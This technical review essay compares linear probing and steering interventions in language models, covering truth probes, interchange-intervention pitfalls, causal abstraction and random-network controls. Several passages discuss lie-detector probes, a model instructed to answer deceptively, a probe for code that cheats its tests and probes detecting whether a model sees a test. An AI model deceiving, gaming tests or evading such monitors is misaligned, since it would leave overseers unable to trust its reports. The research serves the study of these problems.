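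Dropping that component probably would not fix the OLS probe. The variance along the whole OLS direction is 1.16 × 10⁻⁸, so even if the remaining 8.5 percent of the squared weight accounts for all of it, the variance along the rest would be only about 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.10 along the ridge direction. But the 91.5 percent is a poor example of a network encoding information without using it, and the squared weights are weak evidence of where the probe gets its accuracy.

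### An inert direction does not make a variable unused

Ridge and DAS edits change the output at the same site where OLS edits don't, so Llama does use the birth years stored at layer 8, and the small transformer does use its belief states. The OLS results alone could suggest that neither model uses this information. Xun's steering tests on the Pythia models might likewise have worked with other directions.

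Running the regression backwards, to predict the activations from the target, can give a better direction. In the example, the resulting edit moves the used coordinate by 1 and the unused one by 0.0001 for each unit of the target. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, with six language models that read long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They decoded the beliefs with OLS, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, but made their edits with the backward regression. Edits in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions toward those implied by the new belief, while inserting random beliefs did not. Editing along the OLS weights instead might have led them to conclude wrongly that the models do not use the beliefs.

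Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, also separates the weights that predict a property from the directions that encode it. The method first finds features of a release year that a weighted sum of activations can predict, then regresses the activations on those features. Adding the resulting directions to Llama-2-7B's activations at the title of a song, film or book made the model more likely to give the target year. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. This is further evidence that the model uses information about dates around the layer that Emneby and colleagues chose.

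Sometimes the information at a site doesn't affect the output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fitted ridge probes only to the 8 loudest components, to avoid the quiet ones. Minimal edits based on these probes steered Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, toward the predictions implied by a different belief. But for one kind of hidden Markov model, the probes read the belief well in the first three layers, where edits did nothing. Replacing the whole set of activations there also failed, so a poor probe direction can't explain the result. Both interventions probably failed because they changed only one position in the sequence, and later layers could still collect the information from the others. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but replacing all the activations never worked.

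Even a successful edit may not identify exactly which variable the network represents. For Mess3, the three belief probabilities and the three next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, as Balcells and colleagues point out. A linear probe therefore cannot distinguish a network that tracks the hidden state from one that tracks only its next prediction, and just before the output layer, the network needs only the prediction. Some other hidden Markov models can separate the two, because different beliefs can imply the same next prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that represent separate beliefs about two interacting agents, and replaces these beliefs with ones from another sequence. Partial replacement produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the output depends smoothly on the belief.

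The birth-year edits have a similar problem. When Heinzerling and Inui edited one numeric property in Llama-2-7B, such as birth year, the strength of the edit had a mean rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's answers about that property and 0.53 with its answers about other properties, such as population or longitude. They suggest that the directions they edited may partly encode a general sense of small and large numbers. Some of the overlap is legitimate, since someone born later will usually also die later. Emneby and colleagues scored only the birth decade, so their ridge and DAS directions could have the same side effects.

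### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues recommend that researchers fit probes with a range of penalties and keep the probe with the lowest intervention loss. Researchers usually choose the penalty by how well the probe predicts. *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, uses logistic probes, which predict categories, for steering, but tunes the penalty on validation data.

Their recommendation is sensible when the aim is to steer a model. To use it as evidence that the model uses a feature, researchers should choose the penalty on some pairs of inputs and report the loss on others, because using the same interventions for both would make the score somewhat too favourable. They also need to know what the correct output would be after the edit, which is easy for a birth decade but much harder for a property such as whether the model represents a statement as true.

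It is also unclear how often the choice of method matters in practice. On Llama, held-out accuracy was enough to reject the OLS probe, and using it to choose the ridge penalty might have produced a probe that steers almost as well as the best one. Emneby and colleagues don't report how those two probes compare, which would show what the interventions add for researchers who already use ridge regression.

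The theory explains why OLS tends to choose quiet directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the recommended alternative, ridge regression, will find the directions a network uses. A network could use a quiet direction, which the ridge penalty would then suppress. The evidence that ridge works comes from one small transformer and one language model, both with continuous targets. Most probes in interpretability research are logistic, and Emneby and colleagues have not yet extended the theory or the experiments to them.

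## Truth probes: similar accuracy, different effects on answers

Truth probes use a language model's activations as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers would like to use these probes to detect when a model gives a false answer even though its activations contain the right one. Because truth is a yes-or-no label, they often fit the probe's weights by logistic regression. A simpler method classifies statements about as accurately but can change the model's answers far more.

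### Training on true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama-2 models. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies still use the paper's data and probe. The data include simple true statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and false ones that name the wrong country. Other datasets contain translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers, or negated versions of the statements.

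They ran an interchange experiment to decide where to probe. The model had to label a false statement that placed Chicago in Canada. They copied activations, one token and layer at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and checked whether the answer moved toward TRUE. As expected, copying had an effect at the city's name and at the position where the answer appears. It also had an effect at the end of the statement. Activations there probably summarise the whole claim, so they trained their probes there.

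Logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as its direction, so it needs no optimisation.

### Why logistic regression can tilt

In a simple two-dimensional example, each statement is a point. Truth moves a point horizontally, so true statements start at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, shifts each point by up to one unit either way along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The true statements then form a slanted line segment, and the false ones form a parallel segment to its left.

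The second feature averages out, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction. Along this horizontal direction the streaks come close together, with the lowest true statement at 0.4 and the highest false one at −0.4. Along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the streaks, every true statement scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8. When a line can separate two classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees from the truth direction. Both probes classify every point correctly.

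This is Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filter and pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes this connection for linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression. If Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes, the filter is Σ⁻¹Δμ and the pattern is proportional to Δμ. A strong ridge penalty also pushes a probe toward the direction of Δμ.

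The tilt between the two directions can be small in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way. For compassion, the cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

### Changing Llama-2's answers

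Marks and Tegmark then asked the models to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it for each true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's reading from its average for false statements to its average for true ones.

Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a set of statements. For edits to false statements, the normalized indirect effect is

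(D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If the three values of D are 0.1, −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. An effect of 1 means that the model labels edited false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Each cell gives the effect for logistic regression first, then for the difference in means:

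| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
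| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

In the first four rows, the difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The advantage was mostly in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, either probe's direction could turn TRUE into FALSE almost completely.

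As with Emneby and colleagues' OLS probes, part of the gap comes from how the researchers scaled the edits. In the drawing, the logistic edit is (1.28, −0.96), so it covers only 1.28 of the 2 horizontal units between the average false and true statements. In general, an edit tilted by φ covers a fraction cos²φ of that distance, which is a quarter at 60 degrees. The gap is still evidence that the later layers don't read the statement with logistic regression's weights, because if they did, both edits would have worked equally well.

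But the difference in means has the same drawback as mean projection. It includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, so a strong effect does not show which of those differences caused it.

The last row of the table shows why this is a problem. Marks and Tegmark trained those probes on text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no labels for truth. The probes classified true and false statements poorly overall, yet the difference in means still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so the edit may have worked by making a statement seem plausible.

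The negated city statements are some evidence that plausibility does not fully explain the results. True negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones, with a correlation of −0.63 between truth and probability, because "France" is a likely next word after "Paris is not in". Including negated statements in training should weaken any plausibility direction, but the effects in the smaller model rose from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97. By contrast, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate but their edits much weaker, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising and did not explain.

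### A study with the opposite ranking

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also included statements about invented places, drugs and words, which they labelled neither true nor false. Combining each model with each data set gave 48 tests of four probes. Besides the difference in means, they used:

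- a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between classes
- TTPD, which fits one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains a negation
- sAwMIL, their own method, which learns from every token in a statement which ones carry the signal

Their steering test cuts the sentence off before the word that would make it true or false. The model processes "The city of Riga is in", and the researchers push the activations at the last token up or down along the probe's direction. They then measure

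β = (C₊ − C₋) − (R₊ − R₋)

where C₊ and C₋ are the changes in the log probability of the correct ending after the upward and downward push, and R₊ and R₋ are the same for a random ending of equal length. If the two pushes change the correct ending by 0.5 and −0.3 and the random one by 0.2 and −0.1, β is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. The final score is the absolute value of β divided by the standard deviation of what the analysis leaves unexplained. These are the results for the stronger of two pushes:

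| Probe | Pooled score (95% interval) | Significant effects, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.155 (0.116 to 0.193) | 24 |
| SVM | 0.334 (0.267 to 0.402) | 34 |
| TTPD | 0.411 (0.332 to 0.491) | 40 |
| sAwMIL | 0.439 (0.357 to 0.520) | 41 |

The difference in means scored lowest of the four methods, and the SVM scored about twice as high. Logistic regression was not among the four, but the SVM is its closest counterpart because both favour a wide gap between classes.

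The scores are not comparable with Marks and Tegmark's, even though both papers abbreviate their measure as NIE. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the researchers made their edits at different points in the text. Marks and Tegmark made theirs at the end of a finished statement, where they had also trained the probes, and asked whether the statement was true. An unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in" is not yet true or false, so a direction that separates true finished statements from false ones need not favour the right ending.

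The size of the push may also matter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set it to three standard deviations of each probe's scores. In their published algorithm, the difference-in-means probe corrects its scores for the covariance of the activations but stores the uncorrected difference as its direction, so three standard deviations could be a much stronger or weaker push for this probe than for the SVM. Taking the absolute value also counts a direction as effective when it makes correct endings less likely. Finally, the SVM and sAwMIL learned to separate true statements from both false and undecidable ones, while the difference-in-means probe used only true and false statements. Running both tests on one model with the same set of directions would show which of these differences matters.

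The choice of probe may also matter less in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they did better than chance on all six, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward the kind of probe made almost no difference. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the distinction. These results measure accuracy, but they are consistent with the narrower gap in steering that Marks and Tegmark found in their 70-billion-parameter model.

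### Which features carry the effect?

A direction that changes answers may combine many features, only some of which affect them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for something recognisable.

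The model was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. The probe was again TTPD, but the two studies fitted it differently and so tested different directions. Tiwari and colleagues predicted the activations from the labels, which gives a direction close to the difference in means, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's algorithm predicts the labels from the activations.

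The direction clearly had an effect, because removing all of it changed 18.1 percent of the answers. To find out which features were responsible, the researchers did the following:

1. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's.
2. They ranked them again by how steeply the model's preference for True over False changed with each feature's strength.
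3. They removed features near the top of both rankings, the same number that ranked high only for the probe, and the same number of random ones.

The rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the overlap stayed at about 12 percent for lists of other lengths. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still gave a valid True or False every time. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

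Alignment alone is a poor guide because a feature can point the same way as the probe but hardly ever be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction did. The probe did help find the features that matter, so the paper's title overstates its result.

They left logistic regression out of the main analysis because its weights depended so much on the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every penalty strength they tried, but under the heaviest penalty, only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights were also in the top 30 without a penalty (a Jaccard overlap of 7 percent).

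Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, and in a run with 800 statements its accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The model changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and about 74 of these 90 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It had originally answered True 710 times, so more True answers could change, but they also changed at a higher rate (12 percent, compared with 4 percent of the False answers).

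The direction of the flips is also evidence about what the features represent. If the model worked out whether a statement was true and then reversed the answer, as instructed, removing its evidence that the statement is true should make it answer True more often. Instead, it answered False. The features therefore seem more likely to push the model toward the word "True" than to represent knowledge of the facts. This evidence is weak, though, because the model answered True to almost everything, so it was hardly following the instruction to deceive.

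The method also depends on the autoencoder preserving the information the probe uses. In a second test, on a probe for code written to cheat its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of the probe's signal. Removing features then changed the probe's predictions from the rebuilt activations but hardly affected its predictions from the original ones.

### What else a truth probe can read

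A probe's accuracy cannot show whether it mixes correlated features, the problem Kumar and colleagues described. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be the target and N an unrelated attribute, or nuisance, each either 0 or 1. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe's output is at least 1 when T is 1 and at most 0.5 when T is 0. Both probes therefore rank every example where T is 1 above every example where T is 0, which gives them an AUROC of 1, but only the second probe's output changes when N alone changes.

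Klein measured how often this happens with probes for sentiment and occupation in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The target and nuisance agreed in 90 percent of the training data. Klein then used texts edited to change only the nuisance, and divided the shift in the probe's score by the gap in score between the target's two classes. Among Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best one, changing a person's gender moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap. Changing what a restaurant review said about the food moved the score for its opinion of the service by 54 to 83 percent. More accurate probes were less sensitive to the nuisance in some settings and more sensitive in others.

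Training on data in which the target and nuisance were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect. Adding negations to a truth data set works similarly because it breaks the link between truth and plausibility. But Klein did not test truth probes. The edits also changed the text, so the results concern what a probe responds to, not what the model uses.

The setting in which a model makes a statement can affect a truth probe's accuracy as much as the statement's content. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies a standard truth probe to a model playing characters whose claims contradict the facts. The probe scored 0.63 and 0.61 on two versions of the test, close to chance. Probing the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised both scores to about 0.90. Changes in wording can have a smaller effect. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a lie probe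 reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its own honesty. Rewording the question lowered the median accuracy across models only from 0.82 to 0.79.

Adding background text changes the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed the difference between true and false completions of the same statement, with and without a relevant passage. In all four models they tested, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle layers, but never the same. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it. The size of these changes did not consistently correlate with changes in the probability of the answers.

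Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar dependence in difference-in-means directions for detecting whether a model is processing a test. Directions from different wordings of the prompts had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, while directions from one wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible across tasks and still depend largely on the prompt's wording. Noël did not measure truth directions, though researchers build many of them in the same way.

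### Affecting an answer and consulting the truth

When a model answers honestly, the truth of a statement matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on honest answers could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests such probes in a game where the model should answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. In the middle layers, probes trained on the ally trials still identified the truth when the model was dealing with a rival. In later layers their predictions inverted, as expected if they were tracking the answer.

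Steering has the same ambiguity. In Marks and Tegmark's test, TRUE is always the right label for a true statement, so a direction that merely favoured the word TRUE could have an effect of 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends varying which symbol means true, for instance by having the model answer A for true statements in some trials and B in others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid the problem by scoring the word "Latvia" instead of "True", but a direction that favoured plausible endings over random ones could pass their test without representing truth.

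These experiments justify the claim that some directions found by truth probes affect True/False answers. The claim that the model uses a representation of truth is stronger. If it is correct, the same edit should still work when the answer symbols are swapped and when statements are true but implausible. The edit should also affect more than True/False answers. For example, if it makes the model treat "the Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true, the model should also start to translate "fruta" as "goat".

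## How interventions can mislead

An edit can change a model's answer through a route the model never uses on its own. It can also leave the answer unchanged because another part of the model does the same job. Either way, the result can mislead a researcher about how the model normally works.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

An interchange intervention that copies only one direction combines values from two runs, and the network may never produce that combination itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such an intervention can change the output through a layer that normally has no effect on it.

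Suppose two units have activations (a, b). The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every input, but later layers would respond if it changed, because they add 2b to the score for "are". Normally, then, the two units contribute nothing to the choice of verb. Now take the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a plural run, (1, 0), and put it into a singular run, (−1, 0):

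(−1, 0) + [1/√2 − (−1/√2)]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second unit is now 1, so the score for "are" rises by 2. This wrongly suggests that the model reads grammatical number from the diagonal direction. The score rises only because the diagonal swap turns a difference in the first unit into a change in the second. Swapping either unit alone has no effect, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Swapping both units completely gives (1, 0), which also has no effect.

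Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the model correctly continues "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads. It processes each token separately and had seemed to contribute little. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later.

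The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs. They then swapped each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, using names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen:

| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8 | 0.0 |
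| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that three name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The preference is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, so a drop of 100 percent would bring the average difference to zero. Removing the inert part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is their best evidence that the swap does not reveal anything the MLP learned to do.

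They found similar directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that changed its answer about where the Eiffel Tower is. They also showed that a small permanent change to a layer's weights can work in the same way. This may explain why other researchers could overwrite facts by editing layers that did not seem to store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their replication, DAS changed the answer as intended in 70 percent of cases in the residual stream but only 4 percent in the MLP. Since GPT-2 gets about 92 percent of these sentences right, they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also object that the preference measure can exaggerate a swap's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference drops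 by about 50 percent although the answer stays the same.

That example is not close to what happened, however. The model's average preference corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent drop in that preference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Such a drop would change few answers, but several such components together could change many. The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS may therefore have found only a way to make the model give one particular answer.

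Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion wrongly rejects good directions. They use a small network from the original paper, with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The third unit carries the signal. With an input of 1, swapping in the third unit from a run with an input of 5 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

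The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap the full component along a direction, which amounts to rescaling the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network, though, because the diagonal direction through the first two units also gives 5 after the same treatment. With a single output, only one direction can affect it, so removing the inert part of any useful direction leaves that one. The example is too small to show whether the rescaled test would work for an MLP with 768 outputs.

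A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that, after a rotation of the small network's hidden layer, the diagonal direction plays the role the third unit played before. One could likewise say that GPT-2's MLP contains two signals about name order that normally cancel. They find this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model, whatever the MLP's weights.

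Both sides accept the result in the residual stream. Checking whether activations stay within their natural ranges distinguishes it from the result in the MLP. In the two-unit example, the swap sets the second unit to 1, a value it never takes otherwise. In GPT-2, the MLP's output along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to hardly depended on name order before the swap, but depended on it strongly afterwards. The check has to cover the activations that later layers use, because the swapped component itself always has a natural value. Swapping the whole MLP is a useful second check, since it produces only combinations of activations that occur in real runs.

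### Alignments that fit almost anything

DAS considers only rotations of the activations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require this limit. In this theory, researchers match variables in an algorithm to parts of a network's activations. The network implements the algorithm if changing one of those parts always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable.

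Suppose a task presents two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm labels the first pair "same" or "different", then labels the second, and answers yes if the labels agree. Given two circles followed by a star and a moon, it labels the pairs "same" and "different" and answers no. If a researcher replaces the first label with "different", taken from another input, the algorithm answers yes. If a network implements this algorithm, replacing the activations that correspond to the first label with those from the other input should also change its answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

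Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no grouping of individual units in a trained network matched this algorithm, but that rotating the hidden layer was enough to reveal it. In their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which transformations researchers allow before looking for a match. They compare this choice with the choice of linear maps in neuroscience.

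*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the transformation can be any reversible function. It proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, the transformation can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations to produce that answer.

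A proof that such a transformation exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried. They used the Pythia language models and the task of choosing between two names. Their candidate algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then picks a name accordingly. To match it to the models, they trained reversible neural networks on the outcomes of swaps, much as DAS trains a rotation. The main results were:

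- In untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the interchange accuracy was perfect.
- The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them.
- The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer transformation reached nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint.
- With linear transformations, accuracy approached 100 percent only once that model was fully trained.

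On the shapes task, the most flexible transformation exceeded 80 percent accuracy in an untrained network. An untrained network cannot be following the algorithm, so the accuracy must come from the transformation. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples, but this usual check for overfitting did not reveal the problem. An algorithm that copied the first shape before computing the answer stayed near 50 percent with every transformation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the transformations they trained.

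A large enough transformation can learn the steps of an algorithm that the network doesn't follow, just as Hewitt and Liang's large probe could learn random tags for words. Brain regression has the same problem when the class of mappings is too permissive, and intervening does not remove it. For brains, Thobani and colleagues could choose a mapping by checking what it takes to map one animal's brain onto another's. There is no obvious counterpart to this check for mapping a network onto an algorithm.

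Restricting the transformation to linear maps avoids the worst of this problem, but may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of small recurrent networks that store information nonlinearly, but of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable that way. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, as long as researchers state that they are assuming linearity. Researchers should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Linear maps passed this control in the largest Pythia model, where they aligned the algorithm with the network much better after training than before.

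Geiger and colleagues propose judging competing alignments by how well they generalise and predict. This should help, because a transformation that has memorised how to produce the right outputs for one set of names need not work for new names or different sentence patterns.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately followed the then-common practice of testing many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar weakness. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

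The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If T is the score on the real network and B is the number of randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough for a conventional test. The paper applies this test, with 100 copies each time, to three probing tasks:

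| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer does significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | Even the initial word vectors do much better (R² about 0.45) | The trained model does clearly better by the final layers |

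For the third task, the randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, and only their later layers were random. R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of these copies, while in the trained layers it was slightly higher than in the word vectors. So most of what a probe can read about a place's location comes from its name, and the later layers add a little.

The sentiment result is surprising for a trained model, and the small sample may partly explain it. Each probe had to learn how to weight 768 activations from about 900 sentences, so its accuracy could easily have been noisy. More importantly, the comparison with random networks tests whether training made the property easier to read, not whether the model uses it. Random layers pass on much of their input, and a trained network may use information that it merely passes on, so it can use a property even if probes read that property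 equally well from random networks.

Interventions should also be tested on a randomised copy of the network as a control. Such a copy usually has no sensible behaviour to explain, so a method that finds a convincing circuit in it would probably find one anywhere. The paper describes full randomisation as an easy test to pass, and also suggests using partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels, and copies with only some layers randomised. Each of these rules out a different alternative explanation.

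An explanation that passes a causal test may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could support several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network in interchange tests. Many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers kept only the smallest ones.

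*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes this test, and so does the circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help choose between them.

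A different intervention can distinguish these circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but in a large model researchers may not know where the redundant parts are. The paper recommends that when several explanations still fit, researchers report all of them instead of choosing one.

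### When other parts compensate

The same network shows how an ablation can mislead. Setting A to zero leaves the output correct for every input, and so does setting B to zero. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input. In this network, B's activity stays the same when A is removed, but in brains and language models, other parts may also change their activity in response to the damage.

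One dispute about this in neuroscience concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. In a standard task, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. As the evidence builds up, many LIP neurons fire more or less depending on the decision the monkey is about to make. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and then silenced it with a drug. This did not measurably impair the monkeys' decisions. Silencing area MT, which responds to visual motion, severely impaired them, although MT activity was only weakly correlated with the monkeys' choices.

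We know the drug affected LIP because it changed the monkeys' behaviour in another task, where they chose freely between targets. Katz and colleagues also found that the lack of effect on motion decisions was stable across trials and sessions, which they took as evidence against several forms of compensation. Their result is a clear reason not to infer a causal role from even a strong correlation.

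Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, that unaffected areas had compensated for the silenced LIP neurons. They had used drugs or genetically targeted receptors to silence LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. This clearly biased the monkeys' decisions at first, but the bias faded within a session, and more gradually from one session to the next, although the neurons remained silenced.

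An average over a whole session or many sessions could therefore hide a real contribution from LIP. This may only partly reconcile the two studies, because Katz and colleagues had looked for changes over time. Analysing the first trials separately would help, as would silencing LIP in both hemispheres or together with other areas that carry decision signals. If silencing several areas together impaired decisions, that would show only that the areas are jointly necessary, not what LIP does in an intact brain.

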